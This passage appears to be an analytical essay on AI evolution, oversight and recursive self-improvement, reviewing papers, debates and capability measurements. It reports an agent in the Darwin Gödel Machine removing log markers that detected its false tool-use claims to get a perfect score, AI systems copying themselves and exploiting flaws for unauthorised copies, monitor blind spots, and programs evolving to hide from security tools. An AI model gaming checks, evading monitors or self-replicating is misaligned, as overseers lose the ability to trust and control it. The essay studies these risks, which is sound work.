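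Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, start from the same mismatch between biological evolution and technology, and treat overseeing AI as a skill people can learn. They want schools to teach pupils to pause, question what a system produces and recognise when to step in. They are probably right that laws requiring human oversight rely on a skill that many people lack. But their paper is theoretical and gives no evidence that such teaching works. Schooling is also slow, since a child who starts this year will be there for over a decade, and pausing does not help if a machine has finished its task before anyone can step in.

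### When AI helps with the checking

People can also use AI to speed up their own work, including the work of overseeing AI. For example, a system might take 10,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful, while a reviewer has time to check only 100. If she picks them at random, she will find one harmful action every ten days on average. If an AI monitor picks out the 100 most suspicious actions, and these include nine of the ten harmful ones, she will find nine a day, which is 90 times as many for the same number of checks.

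She now depends on the monitor for the tenth. If she also checks 20 of the other 9,900 actions at random each day, she will find a missed one about once every 495 days. The monitor could therefore have a serious blind spot for more than a year before she had any evidence of it. The risk is greater if the developer built the monitor from the same model as the system it watches, because both may make the same mistakes.

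AI help is safest when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. If an AI tool claims that a program has a security flaw and supplies an input that makes it crash, an engineer can test the claim by running the input. But if the tool reports no flaws, she has to trust it or repeat the search. Much of the work of controlling AI resembles the second case, because people want assurance that a system will not do something.

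Skills can also fade. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish clinics performed without AI before and after the clinics introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. The share in which the doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes at the clinics could be partly responsible, but a drop of that size within months is worrying.

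Boyd and colleagues describe a more complete loss. In the 1820s an epidemic struck the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland and killed the older people who knew how to make kayaks, fishing spears and bows. The survivors remembered these things and badly needed them, but could not work out how to make them. They went without for about 40 years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and showed them how. A company or government that hands its checking to AI can avoid a similar loss of skill only by having some people keep checking by hand, which uses up part of the time the tools save.

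## Whether AI systems evolve, and why they might do so faster

Machines can evolve, although Hawking contrasted them with evolution. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) argues that AI models already meet the conditions for evolution because developers copy them, change their design and training data, and reuse the versions that perform well.

Cars also evolve by that standard, but people don't fear them for it. Whether evolution makes AI harder to control depends on how fast AI systems adapt and on the behaviour that selection favours.

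### A model of three kinds of adaptation

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines how quickly a population recovers after its environment changes. To illustrate the model, suppose birds nest either by a river or on a hill. In dry years only the river nests produce young, in flood years only the hill nests do, and every successful bird leaves two offspring. If half of all years are dry, a lineage grows fastest when half its birds nest by the river.

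Suppose the climate then changes permanently, so that 80 per cent of years are dry. The best share by the river is now 80 per cent. A lineage with all its birds there would die out in the first flood. A lineage that keeps its old habit stays the same size, since half its birds leave two offspring each and the other half leave none. A lineage with the new habit multiplies by 1.6 in a dry year and by 0.4 in a flood year, so over ten typical years it grows almost sevenfold.

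*Growth regret* is the growth a lineage loses by not behaving in the best way, measured as a difference in the average logarithm of growth per generation. If p is the probability of a dry year and f is the share of birds that nest by the river,

growth regret = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − f)]

With p = 0.8 and f = 0.5, the regret is 0.193, which means the lineage with the new habit grows about 21 per cent faster per generation. Lo and Zhao call this starting regret Δ. Close to the best behaviour, regret is proportional to the square of the remaining gap, so halving the gap cuts the regret to a quarter.

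The population can reduce its regret in three ways:

- Under *Darwinian evolution*, no bird changes its habits. A few already have the new habit, and their descendants gradually outnumber the rest. In the long run, regret falls at a rate of 2Δ per generation.
- Under *Lamarckian evolution*, each generation also learns. It closes a fraction λ of the gap between its habit and the best one, and its offspring start from there. The rate is −2 ln(1 − λ).
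- Under *agent-directed evolution*, each generation first produces n variants of its own behaviour. Each variant closes a random part of the gap, up to a maximum fraction ρ. An evaluator picks the best variant, which then learns as before. The rate is −2 ln(1 − λ) + 2G, where G is the average gain from the best variant on a logarithmic scale.

When ρ is 1, G equals 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is 2.93 for ten variants. The table uses ten variants, λ = 0.5 and ρ = 1. In the last column, one bird in 10,000 has the new habit at the start.

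| Kind of evolution | Long-run rate per generation | Regret left after each further generation | Generations to cut regret to 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Darwinian | 0.39 | 68% | About 60 |
| Lamarckian | 1.39 | 25% | 4 |
| Agent-directed | 7.2 | 0.07% | Usually 1 |

The first generation shows why search helps so much. Learning alone takes the birds from 50 per cent by the river to 65 per cent. With search, the best of ten variants closes ten-elevenths of the gap on average before any learning. Learning then halves what remains, so the birds reach about 79 per cent in that generation.

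Darwinian evolution is slow here mainly because the fitter birds start out rare. Their numbers must grow before they affect the average, and Lo and Zhao show that this adds a delay of roughly ln(1/q)/Δ generations, where q is the share they start with. The delay is 48 generations if one bird in 10,000 starts with the new habit, and 72 if one in a million does. If no bird has the habit, selection can never produce it, because the model leaves out mutation. Learning avoids the delay because every bird can improve.

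Lo and Zhao's own simulation uses assumptions that are less favourable to learning and search. The best behaviour moves only from 0.4 to 0.6. Each generation closes a tenth of the gap by learning, and its search tries a single variant that can close at most half. Cutting regret to 1 per cent still takes about 145 generations by selection alone, compared with 22 with learning and 6.2 with search.

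### What the speed depends on

Learning beats selection in the long run only if λ is greater than 1 − e^(−Δ), which is about 0.18 for the birds. With λ = 0.1, the Lamarckian rate is 0.21, lower than the 0.39 that selection achieves without learning. This is because learning makes the two lineages more alike, so the fitter one loses its advantage and selection has less difference to act on.

That condition matters only in the last stage of adaptation, when little regret is left. If one bird in 10,000 starts with the new habit, learning with λ = 0.1 cuts regret to 1 per cent in 24 generations, while selection alone takes about 60. Slow learners can therefore be well ahead for as long as the difference is likely to matter.

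The huge rate for search is less robust, because it depends on a single lucky attempt being able to go almost all the way to the best behaviour. If each variant can close at most half the gap, the total rate with λ = 0.5 cannot exceed 2.8, however many variants the system tries. Even when ρ is 1, each extra variant adds less than the one before. In the bird example, going from ten variants to 10,000 would raise the rate from 7.2 to 21, which is less than triple. OpenAI ran about that many agents at once in September 2026 on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Lo and Zhao also calculate that, to save money, a system should search less on harder problems, where each attempt gains less.

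The model also generously assumes that the environment changes once and then stays the same, that every variant moves in the right direction, and that the evaluator always recognises the best one. In practice, many changes to a computer program make it worse. But the model keeps λ, n and ρ fixed from one generation to the next, which leaves out recursive self-improvement. A system that became better at learning or searching as it went along would speed up more than the model predicts.

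### People inherit learning too

The model's comparison between Darwinian and agent-directed evolution resembles Hawking's comparison between people and machines, but people don't fit the Darwinian case because human culture includes both inherited learning and search. Children start from techniques that their parents' generation improved, and the Greenland hunters tried out different kayak rudders.

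People and AI systems adapt in broadly the same ways, but they differ in speed and scale. Copying a model passes on everything it has learned, while teaching a person takes years and passes on only part of what the teacher knows. An AI system may also be able to try thousands of variants at once.

Most important, a generation in the model is a cycle of improvement and has no fixed length. Suppose an organisation revises its procedures once a year and an AI system revises its own once a week, and each revision closes half the remaining gap. Both have a Lamarckian rate of 1.39 per generation, but that is 1.39 a year for the organisation and 72 a year for the AI system. Judging whether people can keep up requires measuring the length of these cycles, which Lo and Zhao's equations do not supply.

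### Faster towards the wrong target

Search speeds up adaptation towards whatever the evaluator rewards. Suppose 80 per cent of the birds should nest by the river, but the evaluator mistakenly rewards getting close to 30 per cent. With ten variants and λ = 0.5, the share falls from 50 to about 31 per cent in a single generation. The birds have improved greatly by the evaluator's measure, but their true growth regret rises from 0.193 towards 0.534, almost three times as much, and it rises faster with more variants.

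Lo and Zhao give a real example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system in which AI coding agents modify their own code and the system keeps versions that do well on tests. Researchers had added markers to an agent's logs to detect when it falsely claimed to have used a tool. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers. The system rewarded high scores, and removing the markers was a quicker way to get one than using the tool honestly.

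In the model, natural selection eventually corrects such mistakes if some birds keep the right habit, because those birds leave more descendants. Smaller mistakes do less damage but take longer to correct. If one bird in 10,000 has the right habit, its descendants need about 17 generations to make up half the population when the evaluator's target is 30 per cent, and about 1,300 generations when the target is 75 per cent, which is nearly right.

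This correction is less comforting than it may seem, because the "right" behaviour in the model is the one that leaves the most descendants. Lo and Zhao treat it as what the developers intended, but the two can differ. If people wanted one kind of AI and a different kind spread fastest, natural selection would gradually undo the work of an evaluator that was correct from a human point of view.

### Would selection make AI selfish?

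The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that natural selection gives rise to selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development, so future AI agents will have selfish tendencies that erode human control. Preserving itself, deceiving people and gaining power can all help an AI system to spread. Hendrycks made this case in a 2023 paper, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, and outlined it in later slides (Hendrycks 2024).

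Suppose two companies sell AI agents that manage online shops. One agent asks the owner before making a large purchase, and the other does not. If the second makes more money, customers switch to it and rivals copy it. After a few rounds, most agents act without asking, although nobody set out to reduce human supervision.

If Hendrycks is right, LeCun and Zador's reassurance that AI has no survival instinct because it never needed to evolve could become outdated. But in the shop example, competition can also favour caution, because an agent that spends its owner's savings without asking will lose customers to a more cautious one. Selection favours whatever behaviour gets copied, so Hendrycks's argument needs evidence that selfish behaviour is what gets copied.

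*The Selfish Machine* (2025), by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, focuses on who does the selecting and compares AI development to the domestication of animals. Wolves had to survive on their own, while people decided which dogs could breed. Boudry explained in Human Progress that breeders usually kill dogs that attack people, or prevent those dogs from breeding, and that an animal is domesticated when humans control its reproduction. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them roam freely. AI is closer to the dog, because companies decide which models to copy and which to retire.

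Boudry and Friederich accept that this still counts as natural selection on a minimal definition, but they argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that it becomes less so when intelligent people plan it. In a later Quillette article, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Boudry says that the result depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Customers and regulators mostly want obedient, helpful systems, so even ruthless competition between companies might favour such systems.

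The comparison is a good answer to Hendrycks's claim that competition by itself leads to selfishness. It is less reassuring about traits nobody chose. Breeders selected pugs for their flat faces, and many pugs now struggle to breathe. Boudry himself says selection has made AI systems annoyingly cautious and sycophantic, which companies probably did not intend.

### An experiment with bankrupt agents

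In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) produced an unwanted trait of this kind in AI agents. They ran populations of 20 agents that all used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to calculate a sum involving two products of five-digit numbers.

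Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In one market a wrong answer cost 500, so an agent had to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even. In the other, wrong answers carried no penalty, but each token (a word or piece of a word) the agent wrote cost one unit. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it by taking the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents and having the model rewrite it with variation. In a third condition, with no money, they removed and replaced two agents at random every round. They ran each condition ten times.

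| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Average tokens per answer, first to last round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

In each market, the agents evolved toward what the market rewarded, but in the one that charged for tokens they also lost most of their accuracy. Working through a hard sum takes tokens, so selecting for short answers also selected for wrong ones. The model's rewriting of the prompts cannot explain the fall, because accuracy tended to rise when agents were replaced at random. In eight of the ten runs with token charges, every agent in the final round descended from a single founder.

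The agents did not know how the market worked, got no feedback and remembered nothing from one round to the next, so they could not have planned to cut corners. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a population of AI agents can adapt in a direction that neither the agents nor the people who set the prices chose.

It does not show that AI systems will evolve to be selfish. The agents became terse and inaccurate, and none tried to gain power or avoid removal. Pilgrim and colleagues also picked two traits they already knew went together. Customers would soon notice that an arithmetic service was wrong nine times out of ten, and would start paying for accuracy. They would find it harder to correct a trait they cannot easily see, such as a readiness to hide mistakes.

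### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the journal PNAS published a paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, which brought the dispute to a wider audience. They distinguish two scenarios. In a *breeder* scenario, people set the standard of success and control reproduction. In an *ecosystem* scenario, selection arises in an open environment and people lose that control. The breeder scenario is almost the same as Boudry and Friederich's domestication, and both sides consider the ecosystem scenario more dangerous.

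An evolving AI system might become dangerous before it reached human-level intelligence, by taking computers or electricity that people need. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* describes Tierra, a digital world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time without anyone choosing the winners. Parasites evolved, and then parasites of the parasites, though the programs were far too simple to understand what they were doing. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, makes the same point with the rabies virus, which manipulates much more intelligent animals.

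Müller and colleagues also warn that imperfect control selects for resistance, as antibiotics do. Suppose a million unauthorised copies of a program are spreading, and ten of them have a change that hides them from a security tool. The tool deletes 99.99 per cent of the ordinary copies, leaving about 100 of them and the ten hidden ones. If the survivors multiply to a million again in the same proportions, about 91,000 copies are hidden. A second sweep deletes all but about 91 of the ordinary copies and none of the hidden ones. Almost all the remaining copies are then hidden, so the tool is nearly useless unless its makers find a new way to detect the program.

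That example starts after people have lost control. Müller and colleagues think breeding can fail before then, because AI developers select for intelligence, which could help a system deceive its makers or escape. Farmers, by contrast, chose cattle for milk and meat, which did not help the animals escape.

Boudry replied that developers have improved chess programs for decades, and the programs now far surpass grandmasters without being any harder to control. That is true but not very relevant, since a chess program has no abilities outside chess. His stronger point is that a system able to escape would still need a reason to, which he thinks has to come from a programmer or from thousands of generations of blind selection. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis implies that almost any goal could supply such a reason, but Boudry considers that argument weak and speculative. This part of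 the dispute is therefore the older one about whether capable planners will resist being switched off, which cannot be settled by evolutionary theory.

Müller and colleagues had also objected that nobody controls the breeding of models that anyone can download and alter. Some users will select for models that evade filters, and criminals will select for models that can attack. Boudry answered that medieval farmers also bred crops without central control, and that having many breeders with different tastes makes it less likely that all AI will develop in one dangerous direction. This is a fair reply about AI as a whole, but a single dangerous line of models is enough to cause an attack, and he accepts that bad people may breed harmful AI deliberately.

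### The exchange of July 2026

PNAS published a short version of Boudry's criticism, with a reply on 2 July. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued in *Reply to Boudry* that when experts disagree and the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, people should prepare for the worst outcome that experts take seriously. They noted that AI systems had already copied themselves in tests without explicit instructions, and had exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledged that this behaviour was not yet a result of evolution, but said it made a move to the ecosystem scenario possible.

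They also argued that breeders can judge a complex AI system only by how it behaves, so their tests may miss rare but disastrous failures. For example, to be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in a million tasks, testers need to see it complete about three million tasks in a row without a failure. If customers then give the system ten million tasks a day, it could still fail up to ten times a day on average.

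In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answered that dog breeders also judged animals by their behaviour for thousands of years, without knowing any genetics. But a company that misjudges a model may have a million identical copies at work before it finds the fault, whereas a breeder's mistake affects one dog and perhaps a litter.

Boudry was more persuasive about the precautionary principle, the idea that people should act against a serious threat without waiting for scientific certainty. He pointed out that precaution can itself do harm. Several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine during the COVID pandemic for fear of blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots than the vaccine did. People who judge a technology only by its worst possible result overlook what they would lose by giving it up.

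He also denied that today's models deceive anyone in the biological sense. A moth whose wings mimic an owl's eyes carries genes that spread because the trick works, whereas a deployed language model does not leave more copies when it misleads a user. Companies usually train such behaviour away. This is a good reason not to call the deception a product of natural selection, but a person who believes the false statement is still misled, and training might remove only the deception that testers catch.

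The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Both think that AI systems reproducing freely without human supervision would be dangerous and very hard to eradicate, and both want to ban the release of self-replicating agents. The ban is easy to agree on because hardly anyone would lose much by it, so it passes Boudry's cost-benefit test as well as the precautionary one.

They disagree about how near the danger is and how bad it would be. Boudry thinks feral AI will probably appear eventually, by accident or on purpose. He expects a long contest to follow, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems helping to hunt down the feral ones. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, partly because they need them. But a feral program would need people only as long as people ran the power stations and made the chips. Boudry also says such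 a program could threaten everyone's survival only in a fast takeoff, which he considers very implausible.

*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes five checks to measure how close an AI system is to evolving: whether it can start new copies of itself, whether its prompts, memories or code persist in the copies, whether these vary, whether some variants do better than others, and whether the system has access to outside resources such as cloud computers. Pilgrim and colleagues' agents had inheritance, variation and selection, but a script copied them and they could not leave. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face reached outside systems, but that starts a lineage only if escaped copies keep reproducing and changing. These checks are more useful than arguing about whether AI "really" evolves. Rana and Singh also propose limits for releasing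 high-impact agents: no system may deploy itself unsupervised or acquire cloud computers by itself, and developers must be able to revoke every variant. They do not say how much variation or selection is too much.

Lo and Zhao's model is also relevant to timing. Boudry usually speaks of thousands or millions of generations of blind selection. For a program that copies itself once an hour, a thousand generations take six weeks and a million take 114 years. Inherited learning and search could greatly reduce the number of generations needed. But search needs an evaluator, and whoever controls the evaluator acts as a breeder, so fast evolution is not necessarily blind. It would be both if a system chose its own improvements by how well they helped it spread, so it matters who sets the tests in systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine. Boudry points out that people set them in that system.

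### People and AI as one individual

The biologist Paul Rainey and his co-author Hochberg argued in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) that people and AI could also grow so dependent on each other that selection would act on the pair as one unit. Something similar happened earlier in the history of life. The cells of animals and plants descend from a partnership between two microbes that once reproduced separately. One gave rise to the cell's nucleus, and the other became the mitochondria, which supply energy and can no longer live alone.

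For a person and an AI to become a new individual, they have to reproduce as a pair. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, suggested a simple way for this to happen, in which parents copy the contents of their AI devices to their children's devices. Families would then differ in their AI as well as their genes, and the combinations that left the most descendants would spread. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, adds that AI could form its own reproducing lineages and join with people later. An AI that never reproduced could still influence which people thrive, but it would not form a new individual with them.

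He warns that the partner who starts such a union may not end up in charge of it. Selection on the pair would favour whichever arrangement worked best, and people might become like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. They would then lose control without any machine attacking or even competing with them. This supports premise 4 (that the party that falls behind loses control) in a different way, because a machine could take over coordinating people's lives while they remained useful to it.

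Inheritance within families would make this extremely slow. If people with a certain kind of AI had 5 per cent more children than others, and their children always inherited it, the group would need about 94 generations, or about 2,700 years, to grow from 1 per cent of the population to half. By then, people would have replaced their devices many times, and probably changed their opinions many times too.

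Rainey's suggestion about businesses is more urgent. Companies compete, but they do not normally have offspring that resemble them. If a company's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions were all stored in an AI system, its owners could copy the system to a new site and hire new people to work with it. With one round of copying a year and a 50 per cent advantage per round, such companies could grow from 1 per cent of an industry to half in about 11 years. Rainey expects these companies to select, train and keep employees according to how well they comply with the AI's routines.

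Fast-food chains already copy detailed routines from one branch to another, but their staff differ from organelles such as mitochondria because they can resign. Owners and governments can also change the routines. The comparison would be much closer if nearly every employer worked this way and people had no other way to earn a living.

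## Whether AI progress is speeding itself up

Hawking said that a full AI would redesign itself "at an ever increasing rate". By August 2026, several of the people who build AI believed their technology had reached the threshold of the singularity, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). The article defines the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution.

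Evidence that AI progress is speeding itself up is easy to misread, because progress can be fast without accelerating. An ability that doubles every year grows quickly, but at a constant percentage rate. It accelerates only if the doublings come closer together, such as after twelve months, then nine, then six. Even then, AI may not be the cause, since companies might have bought more chips or hired more researchers. Premise 2 (that AI improves faster, partly by its own work) requires acceleration caused by AI's own work, and only that counts as recursive self-improvement.

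The model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) separates these cases with a reproduction number, like the one for epidemics. The number is how many further improvements of the same size an improvement in AI leads to, through better AI research. Gains compound if it is above 1 and die away if it is below 1. Progress can be rapid even below 1, because money and chips also drive it. The number can also pass 1 before anyone notices, because the compounding can be slow. If the number is 1.1 and each development cycle takes six months, the knock-on effect of an improvement takes more than three and a half years to double.

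### When the loop sustains itself

Suppose AI systems can do all of a company's research, and the company has a fixed number of chips. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the software again. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* argues that the outcome depends on whether doubling the research effort at least doubles the quality of the software.

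Whether AI progress speeds itself up depends on what economists call *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If *r* is 1.2, doubling the effort makes the software 2.3 times as efficient (2^1.2), which is more than enough to supply the next doubling of effort, so progress speeds up. If *r* is 0.8, the software becomes only 1.7 times as efficient, and progress continues but keeps slowing down. This puts Bostrom's equation in a form that researchers can measure, with a low *r* meaning that improvements quickly get harder to find.

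Comparing the growth rates of software efficiency and research effort gives a rough estimate of r. If both triple every year, r is 1. If efficiency triples every year but effort only doubles, r is about 1.6.

Even when r is above 1, growth need not reach infinity in a finite time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that this also depends on how long each cycle takes. Suppose one model needs twelve months to produce its successor, the next needs six, the next three, and so on. An unlimited number of models would then appear within 24 months, even if each added the same small gain. If every model needs six months, only four can appear in 24 months, however large the gains. Training runs and experiments take time, so the cycle cannot keep getting shorter for ever. But Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential and never reaches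 infinity, which could be enough for Bostrom's argument.

### How large a jump?

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, tried to put numbers on the loop. They imagined that an AI company replaces every human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast, so that it has 900 times as much thinking to spend on research. The number of chips stays the same. They then ran a simulation many times, drawing its inputs from these ranges:

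| Input | Range | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| r at the start | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Possible efficiency gain before software reaches its limits | A million-fold to 10¹⁶-fold | Not stated |

They concluded that there is about a 60 per cent chance that at least three years of AI progress will happen within one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that at least ten years' progress will. These years are measured at the recent pace of progress. Chips and software have contributed about equally to that pace, so software alone would need to make six years of its own progress to produce three years of overall progress.

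Their formula shows which inputs matter most. Software efficiency has recently doubled about every three months, they assume, and after automation

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

where p measures how much extra labour helps at a given moment. The table below sets p at 0.3, so that doubling the number of researchers raises their output by 23 per cent, and leaves out the limit on how good software can get. It shows how long the company would take to make six years of software progress, or 24 doublings.

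| r | Each doubling compared with the last | With an immediate speed-up of 8 | With an immediate speed-up of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 5% longer | 17 months | 70 months |
| 1.0 | The same | 9 months | 36 months |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter | 6 months | 25 months |

Most of the debate has been about whether r is above 1, but over the first few years the size of the immediate speed-up matters more. A sceptic who is right that r is 0.8 still has to explain why six years of progress in 17 months would be manageable. But if automation only doubles the pace at first, even an r of 1.2 would not cause much of an explosion in those years.

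Davidson and Houlden describe their work as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact figures. They are particularly uncertain how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Their estimate of the immediate speed-up comes partly from surveys, including one of only five researchers. They also assume that nobody pauses to understand the new systems or check that they are safe. Such checks would slow a company down, so the 60 per cent is a forecast of what could happen if people did not intervene.

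### Chips and experiments

AI researchers have to test their new ideas, usually by training a model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of its models, and the rest for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. A company that automated its researchers without buying more chips would have far more ideas but the same capacity to test them.

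How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. If research output depends one-third on labour and two-thirds on computing power, 900 times as much labour raises output less than tenfold (900^(1/3) = 9.7). If the two matter equally, output rises thirtyfold. If every idea needs an experiment of a fixed size, more thinkers add nothing once all the chips are in use, though they might choose better experiments.

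In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) used the one-third share and found that the shortage of computing power cuts the returns to research about threefold, to below 1. Davidson and Houlden also allowed for the shortage but estimated 1.2. It is hard to tell from past data which estimate is right, because companies have usually expanded staff and computing power together. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they achieve. Only the large AI companies could run that experiment at full scale, and it would be expensive.

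Some algorithmic improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues report evidence that efficiency before fine-tuning has improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If this is true of algorithms in general, a company with a fixed number of chips would soon have methods that it lacked the chips to use. But researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because their employers kept buying chips, and they might look for different methods if the buying stopped.

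The number of chips would probably not stay fixed. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes two more feedback loops, in which AI designs better chips and helps to manufacture more of them. These loops could sustain an acceleration even if software alone could not, but they would be slower because they require building factories. Revenue from more capable AI also pays for more computing power, though local opposition can delay construction. At least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

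### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the loop can sustain itself for long. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that a claim of sustained, accelerating growth needs strong evidence, and that philosophers' arguments for it are weak. He expects growth to slow as ideas get harder to find and bottlenecks appear. He also points out that exponentially more computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance, for example in chess.

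His best-known evidence is that keeping Moore's Law going took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. This shows that ideas got harder to find, but not that r was below 1. The increase in researchers amounts to 4.2 doublings of effort. Over the same 43 years, the number of components on a chip doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of the component count. If denser chips had done the research themselves, the loop would have sustained itself easily.

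Thorstad's point about chess is harder to answer, because increasing chip density does not increase intelligence proportionally. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same number of points to a score, a million-fold increase adds only six times as many points as a tenfold one. But the feedback loop depends on how much additional research those points make possible. A few more points might make little difference while a model can only help with small tasks, but a large difference once it can finish a whole project unaided.

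He is right about the burden of proof. Good's "unquestionably" does not meet it, and neither does a simulation whose authors say that guesswork strongly affects the results. But his objections support a low estimate of r. They do not show that the loop must fail, and even a brief acceleration might outpace the work on safeguards.

### Have AI capabilities accelerated?

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, provides the best-known measure of progress. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI models on the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. A horizon of one hour means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour, not that it can work unattended for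 an hour.

| Model | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (tested March 2026) | At least 16 hours |

*Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 update, found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. The horizon grows 3.6-fold a year at the slower rate and 17-fold at the faster one. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Estimates since then from the British government's AI Security Institute and from Anthropic have put the doubling time closer to four months, still considerably faster than before 2024.

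METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models, and it considers any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, quotes METR as saying that Mythos Preview was "at the upper end" of what it could measure without new tasks. So the time horizon clearly grew faster after 2023, but we can't tell from it whether growth kept accelerating through 2026, when AI began to do a large share of AI research.

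The Epoch Capabilities Index has less of this problem. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one scale, so it can compare models that did not all take the same ones. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch found that it rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, almost twice as fast as before. From GPT-5 to Astra it rose at nearly the same rate, about 16 points a year.

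Progress on Epoch's scale sped up once, in 2024, and has been roughly steady since. That steady pace is still very fast. Cunningham and colleagues interpret Epoch's data as showing that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds about 15 points, so AI has been improving each year by about as much as it would from a tenfold increase in computing power.

The date of the speed-up suggests that AI did not cause it. In January 2025 AI still wrote only a few per cent of the code that Anthropic accepted into its systems, according to 董's article *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. The speed-up had begun nine months earlier, around the time companies were developing models that reason at length before answering. By May 2026 AI wrote more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, yet the index was rising at almost the same pace. If AI's own work had already had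 a large effect on progress, one would expect the index to have been rising faster by then.

The technology writer Ramez Naam drew a similar conclusion in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). He judged that the models' results on real research tasks from OpenAI were flat. This is evidence against an explosion under way, but AI could still be speeding up research by a smaller amount that the results don't show. Without AI's help, research might have slowed down as the easier improvements ran out. A model released in September also reflects work its developers did months before, when their AI tools were weaker.

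### How much of the research does AI do?

Public tests cannot show how much AI speeds up its own development, as Anthropic says, so outsiders depend on what companies report. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning Claude does the work and people supervise it only at a high level. The share was about 1 per cent in March and 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, which is a reason for caution about the figures even if the share did rise.

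How much AI speeds up a company depends on how much work is left for people. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work in no time and the rest took as long as before, the company would work 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). It would need to hand over half the work to double its pace and nine-tenths to go ten times as fast. Automating the last few tasks therefore adds much more speed than automating the first few. Human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

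The calculation fits what Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document on testing and safety that it published with the model that September. Although Anthropic has the most striking figures on automation, it found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. This is only limited reassurance, since a pace 1.9 times as fast would produce the same finding.

Other company figures mostly measure how much people use AI. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. Cunningham and colleagues report that, according to OpenAI, the share of its research computing power going to such agents grew 100-fold in six months. That share must have started below 1 per cent, so the growth looks large partly because the starting point was tiny.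 The spending suggests that researchers find the agents useful, but it does not show how much the research improved.

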